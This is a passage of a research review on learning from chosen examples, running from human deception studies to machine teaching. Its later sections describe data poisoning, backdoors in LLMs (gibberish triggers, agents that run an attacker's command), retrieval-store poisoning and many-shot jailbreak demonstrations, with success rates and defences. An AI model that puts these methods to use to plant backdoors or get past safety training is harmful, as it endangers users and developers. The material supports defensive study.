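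Adults also judge a source by what it leaves out. In *Not by number alone*, Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues showed 1,024 adults a cartoon teacher who discovered some or all of a gadget's four functions and then demonstrated some or all of those he had found. Two functions were useful (telling the time and reporting the weather) and two were not (beeping and saying hello). Participants gave a teacher who demonstrated two functions a lower rating if he knew of four than if he knew of only two. The usefulness of the two he showed affected his rating only if he had left some out.

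A model that infers the teacher's $\alpha$ from such omissions accounted for 96% of the variation in average ratings across 15 conditions. It can estimate trustworthiness from a teacher's record, but it covers only teachers who range from indifferent to good. Participants also saw exactly what the teacher knew, which real learners seldom do.

### Detecting misleading selection

*To catch a liar* (Montague, Navarro and colleagues, 2011) tested whether learners notice deception as it happens. Pairs of students, each with an informant and a learner, played a game about buried money. The informant could see a rectangular plot that the learner had to find. For each of 20 plots, the learner had five turns to ask for a hint or dig at a chosen spot. Digging always revealed the truth. Learners knew their informant might be helpful or deceptive, but not which.

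Deceptive informants lied in 41% of their hints. Many of their other hints were true but nearly useless, such as that no money lay at some spot far from the plot. Learners with deceptive informants drew much less accurate rectangles than those with helpful informants, but they dug to check only 29% of the hints they received, almost the same share as the other group (28%), and 19 of the 52 learners never checked one.

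Afterwards, learners rated their informants from 1 (extremely deceptive) to 21 (extremely helpful). Helpful informants averaged 16.6 and deceptive ones 9.5, so learners could tell the two apart, although they rated the deceptive ones only slightly below the neutral midpoint of 11. The ratings closely followed how often checks had confirmed a hint or exposed a lie. Checking is less useful against an informant who misleads without lying, because every hint will turn out to be true.

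Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2023), in *Inferring the truth from deception*, studied that harder case. In two experiments, about 1,600 people tried to guess rectangles on a grid, using four true clues that each marked a point inside or outside the rectangle. The clues came from a provider who was helpful, random, misleading or uninformative. The last two were both hostile, but the misleading provider expected the learner to be trusting, while the uninformative one knew that the learner was aware of the hostility. Half the participants read a story that described the provider, and the others had only the clues. In the second experiment, participants also saw the true rectangle after every other round. At the end, the researchers asked everyone which kind of provider they had faced.

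| Provider | Story | Story and feedback | Neither | Feedback only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 82% | 94% | 46% | 76% |
| Random | 64% | 51% | 30% | 30% |
| Misleading | 83% | 81% | 5% | 3% |
| Uninformative | 89% | 82% | 47% | 47% |

The table gives the share of correct answers. For the two hostile providers, the researchers accepted either "misleading" or "uninformative", so a random guess would have been right half the time. Without a story, only 5% and 3% of participants recognised the misleading provider as hostile. Almost everyone thought she was a helpful or random provider, even after repeatedly seeing how far the true rectangles were from what her clues suggested.

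Participants who knew that the provider was hostile struggled to use that knowledge. On the rounds that Alister and colleagues analysed, everyone saw identical clues, so any difference in the rectangles came from beliefs about the provider. The model predicts that a learner facing a hostile provider should usually draw a large rectangle, because the clues no longer mark its corners. Most participants drew small ones. With feedback, they drew somewhat larger rectangles and behaved roughly as if the clues were random, and many said they had just guessed. The model treats every rectangle as equally likely at first, which may exaggerate the gap between its predictions and participants' choices if people expected small or medium rectangles.

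Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026), in *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, call this pattern a "helpful bias". They had earlier suggested that playing the provider might help people cope better with hostile providers. In the later work, that experience made it harder for people to learn from random clues. Teaching first had also strengthened pedagogical inferences in the rectangle and causal games, but such inferences hinder learning when nobody chose the clues to help.

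The bias does not affect everyone equally. In *Where the truth lies* (Navarro, Ransom and colleagues, 2019), a sequel to the treasure-map study, people acted as both deceivers and targets, again without lying. One group let the context and content of a message shape their view of the other person's intentions, while a second group was equally cautious in every situation. Senders in the first group misled more often, and receivers were easier to mislead.

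People can become more cautious without getting better at detecting deception. The Association for Psychological Science's *Truth and Lies, Courts and Spies* describes research by Spellman in which people became more reluctant to take the riskier option when they heard that a source was trying to deceive them. Spellman concluded that suspicion makes people more conservative but not better at deciding.

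### When the sender knows how suspicious the learner is

A sender who expects suspicion can adapt to it, and honest senders do so too. Perfors, Navarro and Shafto (2018), in *Stronger evidence isn't always better*, asked 566 people to imagine being journalists and to quote up to three of their interviewees. All but one of the interviewees strongly supported a claim. Most participants quoted the dissenter, equally often whether there were five interviewees or fifteen. The fifteen interviewees' average confidence in the claim was 87%. Three quotations average 63% with the dissenter and 93% without, so leaving the dissenter out gives a figure closer to the average of the whole group.

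In a second study with 571 people, readers more often judged the journalist biased when all the quotations agreed. Journalists may include the dissenter to avoid that judgement, though Perfors and colleagues did not establish the journalists' motive. If that is the reason, readers' suspicion leads honest writers to make a strong consensus look weaker than it is.

Hostile senders in the treasure-map game responded to suspicion by saying less. This protected the explorer from a false conclusion but also withheld useful information. Some of the misleading hints ruled out two of the four maps, which would have helped an explorer who ignored what they seemed to suggest. A learner who could use this extra information would therefore do best to be suspicious while appearing to trust, but the people whom Alister and colleagues put in this position mostly could not use it.

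If an attacker knows that a learner is suspicious, the learner's protection depends on how they act on the suspicion. One response is to reverse the message, as the four-year-olds did when they chose the cup the puppet hadn't pointed to. This works only while the puppet keeps lying. A puppet that expected the reversal could point to the right cup and send the child to the empty one. *Who's the deceiver* (Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini) studies games in which players can deceive by telling the truth. A provider of examples can do the same. If the provider expects the learner to draw the largest possible rectangle, they can safely show points near the true edges.

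The learner could anticipate this too, and the sender could anticipate that. Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, point out that such reasoning usually converges when two people share a goal but may cycle endlessly when their goals conflict. To get definite predictions, they assume that each player expects a mixture of opponents who think different numbers of steps ahead, and then thinks one step further. They also found that people fit their lies to what the audience believes, even when the liars know those beliefs are wrong. A learner who tries to out-think the attacker therefore has to guess correctly how far ahead the attacker thinks.

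A learner can sometimes recover information from a hostile source if lying takes effort. In *Inferring truth from lies* (Oey and Vul, 2022), a sender drew red and blue marbles and could misreport the number of red ones by clicking on marbles to change their colour. Judges knew whether the sender wanted them to guess too high or too low. They lowered their estimates by about seven marbles when the sender wanted a high guess and raised them by about six when the sender wanted a low one. They corrected less when large lies required many more clicks. The sender was a computer whose lies averaged five marbles in every condition, so the judges corrected in the right direction but slightly too far.

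That computer did not adapt to the judges. A sender who expected a correction of seven could have told a bigger lie, but the extra clicks would have limited its size. Someone who selects true examples faces no similar limit, because showing 2, 2, 2 takes no more effort than showing 2, 18, 202.

The most robust response is to read nothing into the choice of examples and use them only to rule concepts out, as a learner who assumes weak sampling does. If every example is true, the true concept $h^*$ always survives, and its posterior is

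$$P(h^* \mid x) = \frac{P(h^*)}{\sum_{h' \text{ fits } x} P(h')} \;\ge\; P(h^*)$$

The sum is at most one, so true examples cannot push belief in the truth below its prior. Knowing that the learner follows this rule does not help an attacker, whose best option is to show examples that rule nothing out. But this guarantee holds only if the examples are true. A single false statement that c does not belong would reduce belief in {a,b,c} to zero.

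This rule also makes some lessons impossible. If the true concept is {a} and the teacher can show only members of the concept, every example will be "a", and the learner's belief in {a} will stay at one third no matter how many examples the teacher shows. A helpful teacher can solve this by also showing what does not belong, because a single true statement that b is outside the concept leaves only {a}. The learner then needs to trust only the example's label, not the teacher's reasons for choosing it.

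## The smallest set of examples that produces a chosen result

Just as the single label "b does not belong" identifies {a}, the label "c belongs" identifies {a,b,c}. The concept {a,b} needs two labelled examples ("b belongs" and "c does not"). The hardest of the three needs two examples, so this set of concepts has a teaching dimension of two. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define the teaching dimension of a class of concepts $C$ as

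$$\mathrm{TD}(C) = \max_{c \in C}\; \min_{\tau \in T(c)} |\tau|$$

Here $T(c)$ contains every list of labelled examples that fits the concept $c$ and no other concept in the class, and $|\tau|$ is the length of the list $\tau$. The teacher finds the shortest such list for each concept, and the length of the longest of these is the teaching dimension. Because the learner may settle on any concept that fits all the examples, the teacher and learner can't agree on a code, such as showing the fifth object to mean the fifth concept.

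Some very simple classes take many examples to teach. Suppose there are 100 objects and 101 concepts: "all the objects" and, for each object, "everything except this one". The teacher can teach "everything except object 37" with one example, by showing that object 37 does not belong, but needs all 100 objects to teach "all the objects", because each positive example rules out only one of the other concepts. Goldman and Kearns use this class to show how large the teaching dimension can get.

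The class also illustrates an attacker's advantage. Suppose the objects are possible inputs to a program, and "belongs" means that the program should behave normally. An attacker can teach a hidden exception with one example, but a defender who wants to rule out every exception must supply an example for every input.

### Finding a threshold with 1,000 examples, or ten, or two

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares teaching with ordinary learning on a simple task. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. The correct label is positive at or above some threshold and negative below it, and the learner has to locate the threshold to within 0.001.

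If the examples are random, $n$ of them lie about $1/n$ apart on average, so the learner needs roughly 1,000 to locate the threshold to within 0.001. A learner that can choose which inputs to ask about needs only about ten. It asks for the label of the midpoint, discards the half that cannot contain the threshold, and repeats. Ten halvings shrink the interval by a factor of 1,024. A teacher who already knows the threshold needs two examples, a negative one just below it and a positive one just above, no more than 0.001 apart. Every threshold that fits both examples lies between them. Two examples are still enough for greater precision if the teacher moves them closer together.

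The number of examples needed also depends on the learner. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, point out that a learner who considers every threshold consistent with the examples can never identify one exactly, because infinitely many fit in any gap between the two classes. A support vector machine, a common type of classifier, chooses the middle of the gap, so two points at equal distances on either side of the target teach it the exact threshold.

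Machine teaching generalises this problem to other learners and other costs. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, describes it as finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target. Zhu and colleagues write it as

$$\min_{D,\,\hat\theta}\; \text{TeachingRisk}(\hat\theta) + \eta\,\text{TeachingCost}(D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta = \text{MachineLearning}(D)$$

The learner turns the data $D$ into a model $\hat\theta$. The teacher wants data that bring this model close to the target at a low cost, and $\eta$ sets the weight given to the cost. The problem has two levels because the teacher cannot judge a dataset without working out which model the learner would produce from it.

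### Harm from two true examples

A hostile teacher also needs only two examples. Ma, Nowak and colleagues (2018), in *Teacher Improves Learning by Selecting a Training Subset*, study a learner that puts its threshold halfway between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one. Suppose the true threshold is 0.5, and the teacher shows 0.49 with its correct negative label and 1.0 with its correct positive label. The learner sets its threshold at

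$$\frac{0.49 + 1.0}{2} = 0.745$$

and mislabels everything from 0.5 up to 0.745, or 24.5% of all inputs.

This is close to the worst result that one positive and one negative example can produce if both are labeled correctly, because their midpoint always lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Showing only positive examples causes more errors, because the learner then puts its threshold at the bottom of the range and mislabels half of all inputs.

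The examples show only that the threshold is between 0.49 and 1.0. Guessing the midpoint makes sense if the examples are random, because the threshold is then equally likely to be on either side of it. The attack exploits the assumption that the examples are random.

Ma and colleagues studied helpful selection. Their teacher receives $n$ random, correctly labelled examples and can only discard some of them. By keeping the pair that lies most symmetrically around the true threshold, the teacher reduces the learner's error from the order of $1/n$ to the order of $1/n^2$. With 1,000 examples, the error falls from roughly a thousandth to roughly a millionth. A hostile teacher with the same 1,000 examples could keep a different pair and raise the error to nearly 25%.

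### Poisoning as teaching with a bad target

An attacker who tampers with training data faces the teacher's problem with a different target. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, express the attacker's aim as

$$\min_{D}\; R_A(\hat\theta_D) + E_A(D, D_0)$$

The term $R_A$ measures how far the trained model $\hat\theta_D$ is from what the attacker wants. The term $E_A$ measures the effort of turning the original data $D_0$ into the poisoned data $D$. The attacker keeps this effort small partly to avoid detection.

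Mei and Zhu tried the method on three standard learners, using attack goals they had made up. They altered the measurements in a dataset of 1,600 wines so that alcohol alone seemed to determine quality. With a dataset of 4,601 emails, they made a spam filter ignore the word "credit". The optimised attacks required less effort than simpler attacks with the same result (370 versus 515 for the wines, and 232 versus 390 for the emails).

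Their third example shows how the attack depends on the definition of effort. In records for 1900 to 2000, the number of days each year on which Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen fell by about 0.1 days a year. The attacker wants to hide this warming trend. The attack needing the least effort adjusts the whole series slightly if effort is the sum of the squared changes, but alters only the last year if effort is the total size of the changes. The formula for fitting a straight line implies that the first attack changes no year by more than about five days, while the second adds roughly 170 frozen days to the last year.

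### What limits the attacker

Mei and Zhu assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm completely, which they call a strong assumption. Zhu and colleagues show what can happen when the attacker is wrong about it. In their example, a learner fits a line $y = \theta x$ but pulls its estimate towards zero with strength $\lambda$. From a single example $(x, y)$ it learns

$$\hat\theta = \frac{xy}{x^2 + \lambda}$$

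A teacher who wants $\hat\theta = 1$ and believes that $\lambda = 1$ shows the point (1, 2). The point is false, but the learner's regularization shrinks the estimate to exactly 1. If $\lambda$ is really 2, the estimate is 2/3. An uncertain teacher can reduce such errors by asking the learner for predictions and using the answers to update its model of the learner.

The smallest set can also be hard to find. Each example rules out some rival concepts, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together rule out all of them. Goldman and Kearns prove that this is equivalent to minimum set cover, an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, proves that the problem is hard even for a natural class of concepts, the regions where two half-spaces overlap.

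The hardness of finding the smallest set offers only partial protection, because an attacker can succeed without it. For one family of NP-hard attacks, *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) shows that a greedy method, which repeatedly makes the most useful single change, guarantees a minimum quality of result.

Text and other discrete data add a difficulty because the attacker cannot adjust a word by a small amount. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Predictions over Discrete Inputs in Machine Teaching*, handle this with a step-by-step search. The search can correct a model's mistakes or cause new ones, depending on the target. Whoever runs it must know the training data and the model's architecture, and must query the model repeatedly.

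The remaining limit is the difficulty of getting each example into the training data. Much of a language model's training data comes from the public web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines whether text that attackers place on web pages they do not own survives developers' filters. According to the paper, earlier work had focused on narrower sources such as Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in a modern training set. How much this difficulty protects a model depends on how many documents an attack needs.

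### How few documents an attack on a large model needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). The researchers trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and trained additional models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data and trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents.

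The poisoned documents planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The intended behaviour here was to produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and they counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised it by more than 50.

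With 250 or 500 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

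The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples the attack required barely changed when the total number of examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. According to an equation they fitted to the results, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000, though they warn that other equations could fit equally well.

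The class of "everything except one" concepts suggests why adding clean data does little to weaken a backdoor. "Behave normally" and "behave normally except after the trigger" require the same behavior on every document that lacks the trigger, so no amount of ordinary text can rule out the backdoor. This explanation is only approximate, because a language model does not learn by listing possible concepts and eliminating them one by one.

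An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general faces a different relationship. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training tokens and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. It approximately followed a power law:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The share of poisoned data matters here because the clean text is directly relevant to the ability under attack. The values of $C$ and $a$ also changed with model size and during training.

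Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors for gibberish survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the finding as applying to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer.

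When the trigger was text that can occur naturally in the user's own files, the attack succeeded by the end of training on 13.1% of test prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With a rare string as the trigger, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked, so a single attempt succeeds less often. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so differences in the amount of data cannot explain the larger models' higher rates.

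The 0.1% share is 100 million tokens, far more than in the earlier study. The attack still had some success on the largest model at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used.

### When the examples are in the prompt

An attacker who controls a prompt can choose both the demonstrations and their order. Choosing and ordering four demonstrations from a store of 100 gives about 94 million possible prompts. Order makes no difference to a learner that follows Bayes' rule and treats the examples as independent, because multiplying the same likelihoods in any order gives the same posterior. Zhu and colleagues distinguish such learners from sequential ones, for which the teacher must also optimise the order.

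Language models can be very sensitive to the order of demonstrations. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that the choice of demonstrations, and even their order, could move GPT-3's accuracy from near chance to near the best results of the time. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2022) found a similar range from order alone in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*. An order that worked well for one model did not carry over to another, so an attacker has to know or probe the particular model to exploit order. These results are several years old, and current models may be less sensitive.

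Many applications pick demonstrations automatically from a store of examples or documents, copying the ones that best match each request into the prompt. Someone who can add entries to the store can influence the prompt without seeing it. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tampered with the stores of a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent. They poisoned less than 0.1% of the entries, and the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average.

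*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) studied attacks on databases of reference texts, which supply facts rather than worked examples. Adding five false texts per targeted question to a database of millions made the attack succeed about 90% of the time. A large database offers little protection against this attack because the model receives only the few texts that the application retrieves.

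Order can also matter in training. When Souly and colleagues placed all the poisoned examples at the end of fine-tuning, the attack worked well with 100 or more of them. It failed when they gradually reduced the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights, because the last examples then had little effect.

### Testing the defences that the theory suggests

The simplest remedy for the misleading pair at 0.49 and 1.0 is to add correctly labelled examples that the attacker did not choose. One at 0.6 would move the learner's threshold to 0.545 and reduce its error from 24.5% to 4.5%. Ten random ones would reduce the error to about 4% on average, and a hundred to about 0.4%.

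This works so well because the learner uses only the two examples nearest the threshold, so the attacker's distant point at 1.0 has no effect. A learner that averages all its examples is less protected. Ten trusted examples mixed with 90 hostile ones would carry only a tenth of the weight.

Trusted examples can also expose false labels. If an attacker labels 0.8 as negative and a trusted example shows that 0.6 is positive, no threshold fits both. Wu and colleagues mention a related method, DUTI ("Debugging Using Trusted Items"), which corrects a training set by changing as few labels as possible. The defender is in effect a second teacher, whose target is a model that agrees with the trusted items.

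Changing labels is the wrong remedy when the attacker has only selected true examples. Suppose the defender uses the trusted example at 0.6 only to check the learner, not to train it. The learner with its threshold at 0.745 gets this example wrong. Relabelling 0.49 as positive would fix that with a single change, but the learner would then have only positive examples, put its threshold at zero and mislabel half of all inputs, about twice as many as before.

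A learner can also ask its own questions. Starting from the attacker's two points, it can narrow the gap to less than 0.001 with nine further halvings, and the attacker does not choose which inputs it asks about. This defence requires an honest source of labels and a learner that uses it. In the game about buried money, people could check any hint by digging, but they checked fewer than a third.

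Mei and Zhu suggest working out which data an attacker would most want to change and having people inspect those first. They did not test the idea, but their lake example indicates its limits. An inspector would notice a year with 170 extra frozen days, but would probably miss changes of five days or less spread over a century.

Another possible defense is to strengthen the learner's preference for small weights. Liu and Zhu show that, in the simplest case, teaching a support vector machine an exact set of weights $\theta^*$ takes $\lambda\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2$ examples, rounded up, where $\lambda$ is the strength of that preference. Doubling $\lambda$ therefore roughly doubles the number of examples needed, including for honest teachers who need the exact weights. However, an attacker usually cares only about the labels the model assigns, and a single invented example is enough to teach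 the boundary that determines those labels, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

For large models, defenders can filter data before training, limit the influence of suspicious data during training, or use a small clean set afterwards to find or remove a backdoor. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods of each kind. Souly and colleagues tested the last approach on models that switched from English to German after a trigger, using German questions with English answers as the clean set. They also tested whether ordinary clean data would remove a different backdoor, and Hu and colleagues did the same for their agents.

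| Study | Poisoned model | Clean data added later | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, switches to German | 100 German questions with English answers | Below 30% |
| Souly and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B, switches to German | 2,000 German questions with English answers | Near zero |
| Souly and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, complies with harmful requests | 100,000 ordinary examples | Near zero |
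| Hu and colleagues | 4-billion-parameter agent, runs the attacker's command | Full clean training as an assistant and agent | 92.7% (any of 32 attempts) |

The rows cannot be ranked precisely because the models, behaviours and measures differ. Still, a hundred examples aimed at the unwanted behaviour removed much of it from GPT-3.5 Turbo, while removing the Llama backdoor with ordinary data took up to 100,000 examples. Continuing Pythia's original training on ordinary text also weakened its German backdoor only slowly.

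The successful trusted examples did not need to contain the trigger, a better result than the theory of consistent learners would predict. But the researchers knew that the unwanted behaviour was answering in German, and they wrote examples to correct it. A defender who does not know what the attacker has taught cannot do the same. The clean data in the study by Hu and colleagues included general safety examples and ordinary computer tasks, yet the success rate for the largest model barely changed, from 92.0% at the first stage of this training to 92.7% at the last.

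Developers would not have discovered the backdoor through standard tests. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. The poisoned agents produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of responses to ordinary prompts without the trigger.

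## How a language model infers which behaviour is being demonstrated

Demonstrations in a prompt can make a model answer harmful requests it normally refuses. Unlike a backdoor, they leave the model's weights unchanged. One explanation is that the model can already produce both behaviours and uses the demonstrations as evidence about which one should come next. Another is that reading the demonstrations works like a brief, temporary round of training. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes both explanations and credits the first to a 2022 paper by Xie and colleagues, who argued that a model infers a hidden task from its examples.

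### A mixture of two behaviours

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, apply the first account to safety. They treat a model's distribution over text as a mixture of two others:

$$P = \lambda P_H + (1-\lambda)P_S$$

The model gives harmful answers under $P_H$ and safe ones under $P_S$. The harmful share is $\lambda$, which lies between 0 and 1. Safety training makes this share small, but Wei and colleagues consider a share of zero unrealistic, partly because the training text contains harmful material.

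The harmful share acts as a prior, which demonstrations update through Bayes' rule. If $D$ is a set of $k$ demonstrations and $\lambda_k$ is the harmful share after the model has read them, then

$$\frac{\lambda_k}{1-\lambda_k} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\cdot\frac{P_H(D)}{P_S(D)}$$

Each harmful demonstration is more likely under $P_H$ than under $P_S$, so it multiplies the odds of harmful behaviour. The demonstrations change the shares of the two behaviours but not the behaviours themselves.

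Wei and colleagues use this model to prove how many harmful demonstrations are enough:

$$k \ge \frac{\ln 2 - \ln\lambda - \ln\varepsilon}{\Delta}$$

With this many demonstrations, the expected harmfulness of the response, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $\varepsilon$ below what $P_H$ alone would produce. The number $\Delta$ measures how easy the two behaviours are to tell apart. Each demonstrated harmful answer must be more than $e^{\Delta}$ times as likely under $P_H$ as under $P_S$.

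Besides the mixture itself, the proof rests on three assumptions:

- Both behaviours give every request the same probability, so only the answers provide evidence.
- Earlier conversation does not affect how either behaviour answers a request.
- The same minimum $\Delta$ applies to every harmful request, and a matching condition applies to safe answers.

Under these assumptions, $P_S(D)/P_H(D)$ is at most $e^{-k\Delta}$. Wei and colleagues show that the remaining gap in harmfulness is at most $(2/\lambda)e^{-k\Delta}$. Setting this bound equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $k$ gives the theorem.

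### Why a smaller harmful share helps so little

Suppose $\Delta = 2$, so that each harmful answer is about 7.4 times as likely under the harmful behaviour, and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. For a harmful share of $10^{-4}$, the formula gives

$$\frac{0.69 + 9.21 + 3.00}{2} = 6.45$$

so seven demonstrations are enough. For a share of $10^{-8}$ the result is 11.05, or 12 demonstrations. Making the harmful share ten thousand times smaller therefore costs the attacker only five more demonstrations. The table shows how the share grows if each demonstration multiplies the odds by exactly $e^2$.

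| Harmful demonstrations | Share starting at $10^{-4}$ | Share starting at $10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
| 4 | 23% | 0.003% |
| 6 | 94% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 8% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 83% |
| 12 | Over 99.9% | 99.6% |

The theorem gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, but the attacker may need fewer. In the second column of shares, 11 demonstrations already bring the harmful share to 97%.

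For safe demonstrations, the theorem replaces $-\ln\lambda$ with $-\ln(1-\lambda)$, which is almost zero for a model with good safety training. In the example, a model with a harmful share of $10^{-4}$ is already within 0.05 of fully safe behaviour before it sees any demonstrations, and the theorem's sufficient number is two only because of slack in the proof. A defender needs to know how many safe demonstrations offset an attacker's harmful ones. If every demonstration is equally strong, each safe one cancels one harmful one, so adding two safe demonstrations raises the number of harmful ones the attacker needs from seven to nine.

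Wei and colleagues also tested harmful demonstrations on real models, including GPT-4, where the attack succeeded for 1% of requests with five demonstrations, 46% with ten, 79% with 15 and 81% with 20. If the success rate equalled the harmful share, every five demonstrations would multiply the odds of success by the same factor. Instead, the odds rose about 84-fold from five to ten demonstrations, 4.4-fold from ten to 15, and hardly at all from 15 to 20. The two-behaviour formula alone does not predict this pattern, but the mixture account can accommodate it if requests have different harmful shares, or if even the harmful behaviour sometimes includes a refusal.

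The assumption about earlier conversation is also doubtful. It implies that, under the harmful behaviour, the way a question is answered doesn't depend on the topic of the preceding text, so a harmful demonstration would be equally effective whether or not it shared the request's topic. Anil and colleagues found that the range of topics did matter, which suggests that a realistic mixture needs more than two behaviours.

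### A learning curve derived from Bayes' rule

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, allow any number of behaviours, which they call tasks. They derive a curve for the probability that a model gives the demonstrated kind of answer after $n$ examples:

1. Before any examples, task $m$ has prior $\rho_m$ and gives the demonstrated answer probability $p_m$.
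2. The examples are independent and, for simplicity, identical. After $n$ of them, the posterior of task $m$ is proportional to $\rho_m p_m^{\,n}$.
3. The probability of the same answer next time is the average of the $p_m$, weighted by these posteriors:

$$p(n) = \frac{\sum_m \rho_m\, p_m^{\,n+1}}{\sum_m \rho_m\, p_m^{\,n}}$$

Real examples differ in length and informativeness, so Arora and colleagues multiply $n$ by a fitted number $K$, the efficiency of learning. They also group the other tasks together, which gives the form they fit to data:

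$$p(n) = \frac{\rho^+ (P^+)^{Kn+1} + \rho^- (P^-)^{Kn+1}}{\rho^+ (P^+)^{Kn} + \rho^- (P^-)^{Kn}}$$

The plus signs mark the demonstrated task and the minus signs mark everything else. Here $\rho^+$ corresponds to the harmful share $\lambda$, and $K\ln(P^+/P^-)$ to $\Delta$.

Suppose the demonstrated task has a prior of 0.01, the answer has a probability of 0.8 under that task and 0.1 under the others, and $K = 1$. The model's probability of giving the answer is 0.11 with no examples, 0.15 after one, 0.37 after two, 0.69 after three and 0.78 after four. With more examples, it approaches a limit of 0.8.

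Safety training could change this curve in several ways. Cutting the prior to 0.0001 would shift the curve about 2.2 examples to the right without lowering the ceiling. Halving $K$ would double the number of examples needed to reach any given point. Lowering $P^+$ would lower the ceiling. An attacker with unlimited examples could overcome a smaller prior, but not a low ceiling or a $K$ of zero.

### Testing the curve

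Arora and colleagues first trained small language models on artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. They generated sequences of symbols from five hidden Markov models, which are random processes that emit symbols as they move between unseen states. Each process supplied about a fifth of the data, so its true prior was one fifth. The language models had between one and 16 layers and at most 114 million parameters. Those with at least three layers learned from examples in their prompts.

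The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as they should have been, and the fitted efficiency was higher when the examples were longer. These results suggest that the law's parameters are not arbitrary, at least for data that really come from a mixture.

The researchers compared the law with three curves that make no Bayesian assumption, including the power law that Anil and colleagues had proposed. They repeated the comparison on seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests, and it often includes safety training. The table gives each curve's typical error as a fraction of the average probability it was meant to match.

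| Curve | Artificial data, whole curve | Artificial data, predicted from first 5% | Seven instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |

The Bayesian law was most accurate only when predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%. Given the first 10%, the power law was slightly more accurate on average. For the seven larger models, most differences between the curves were not statistically significant.

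The researchers tested these models on common-sense facts, logic puzzles, three personality questionnaires and harmful requests. For each test and model, they built 50 prompts with as many examples as would fit. On the harmful requests, they measured the probability of a fixed opening phrase that signals compliance, so the results do not show whether the model would give a complete answer.

All four curves fitted the harmful requests worst. Across the seven models, the Bayesian law's typical error on these requests averaged 62% of the mean probability, ranging from 19% for Llama 3.1 8B to 121% for Gemma 2B. On every other test it was below 20%. The curves therefore fit poorly on the behaviour that matters most for safety, even though their overall averages are good.

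### What instruction tuning changed

Arora and colleagues also asked whether further training removes an unwanted behaviour or only makes it less likely at the start. They trained the small models on data from one of the five processes, either by imitation or by a method that rewards preferred outputs over rejected ones. After enough imitation training, the prior shifted abruptly towards the favoured process, though larger models needed more training. The models also gave lower probabilities to examples from the other processes. The preference method changed the probabilities for all five processes and lowered even those for the favoured one.

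The researchers then compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the fitted prior on harmful compliance and on the undesirable personality traits. But with enough examples, the posterior still rose close to its maximum, so the tuned model could pick up the unsafe behaviour from its prompt.

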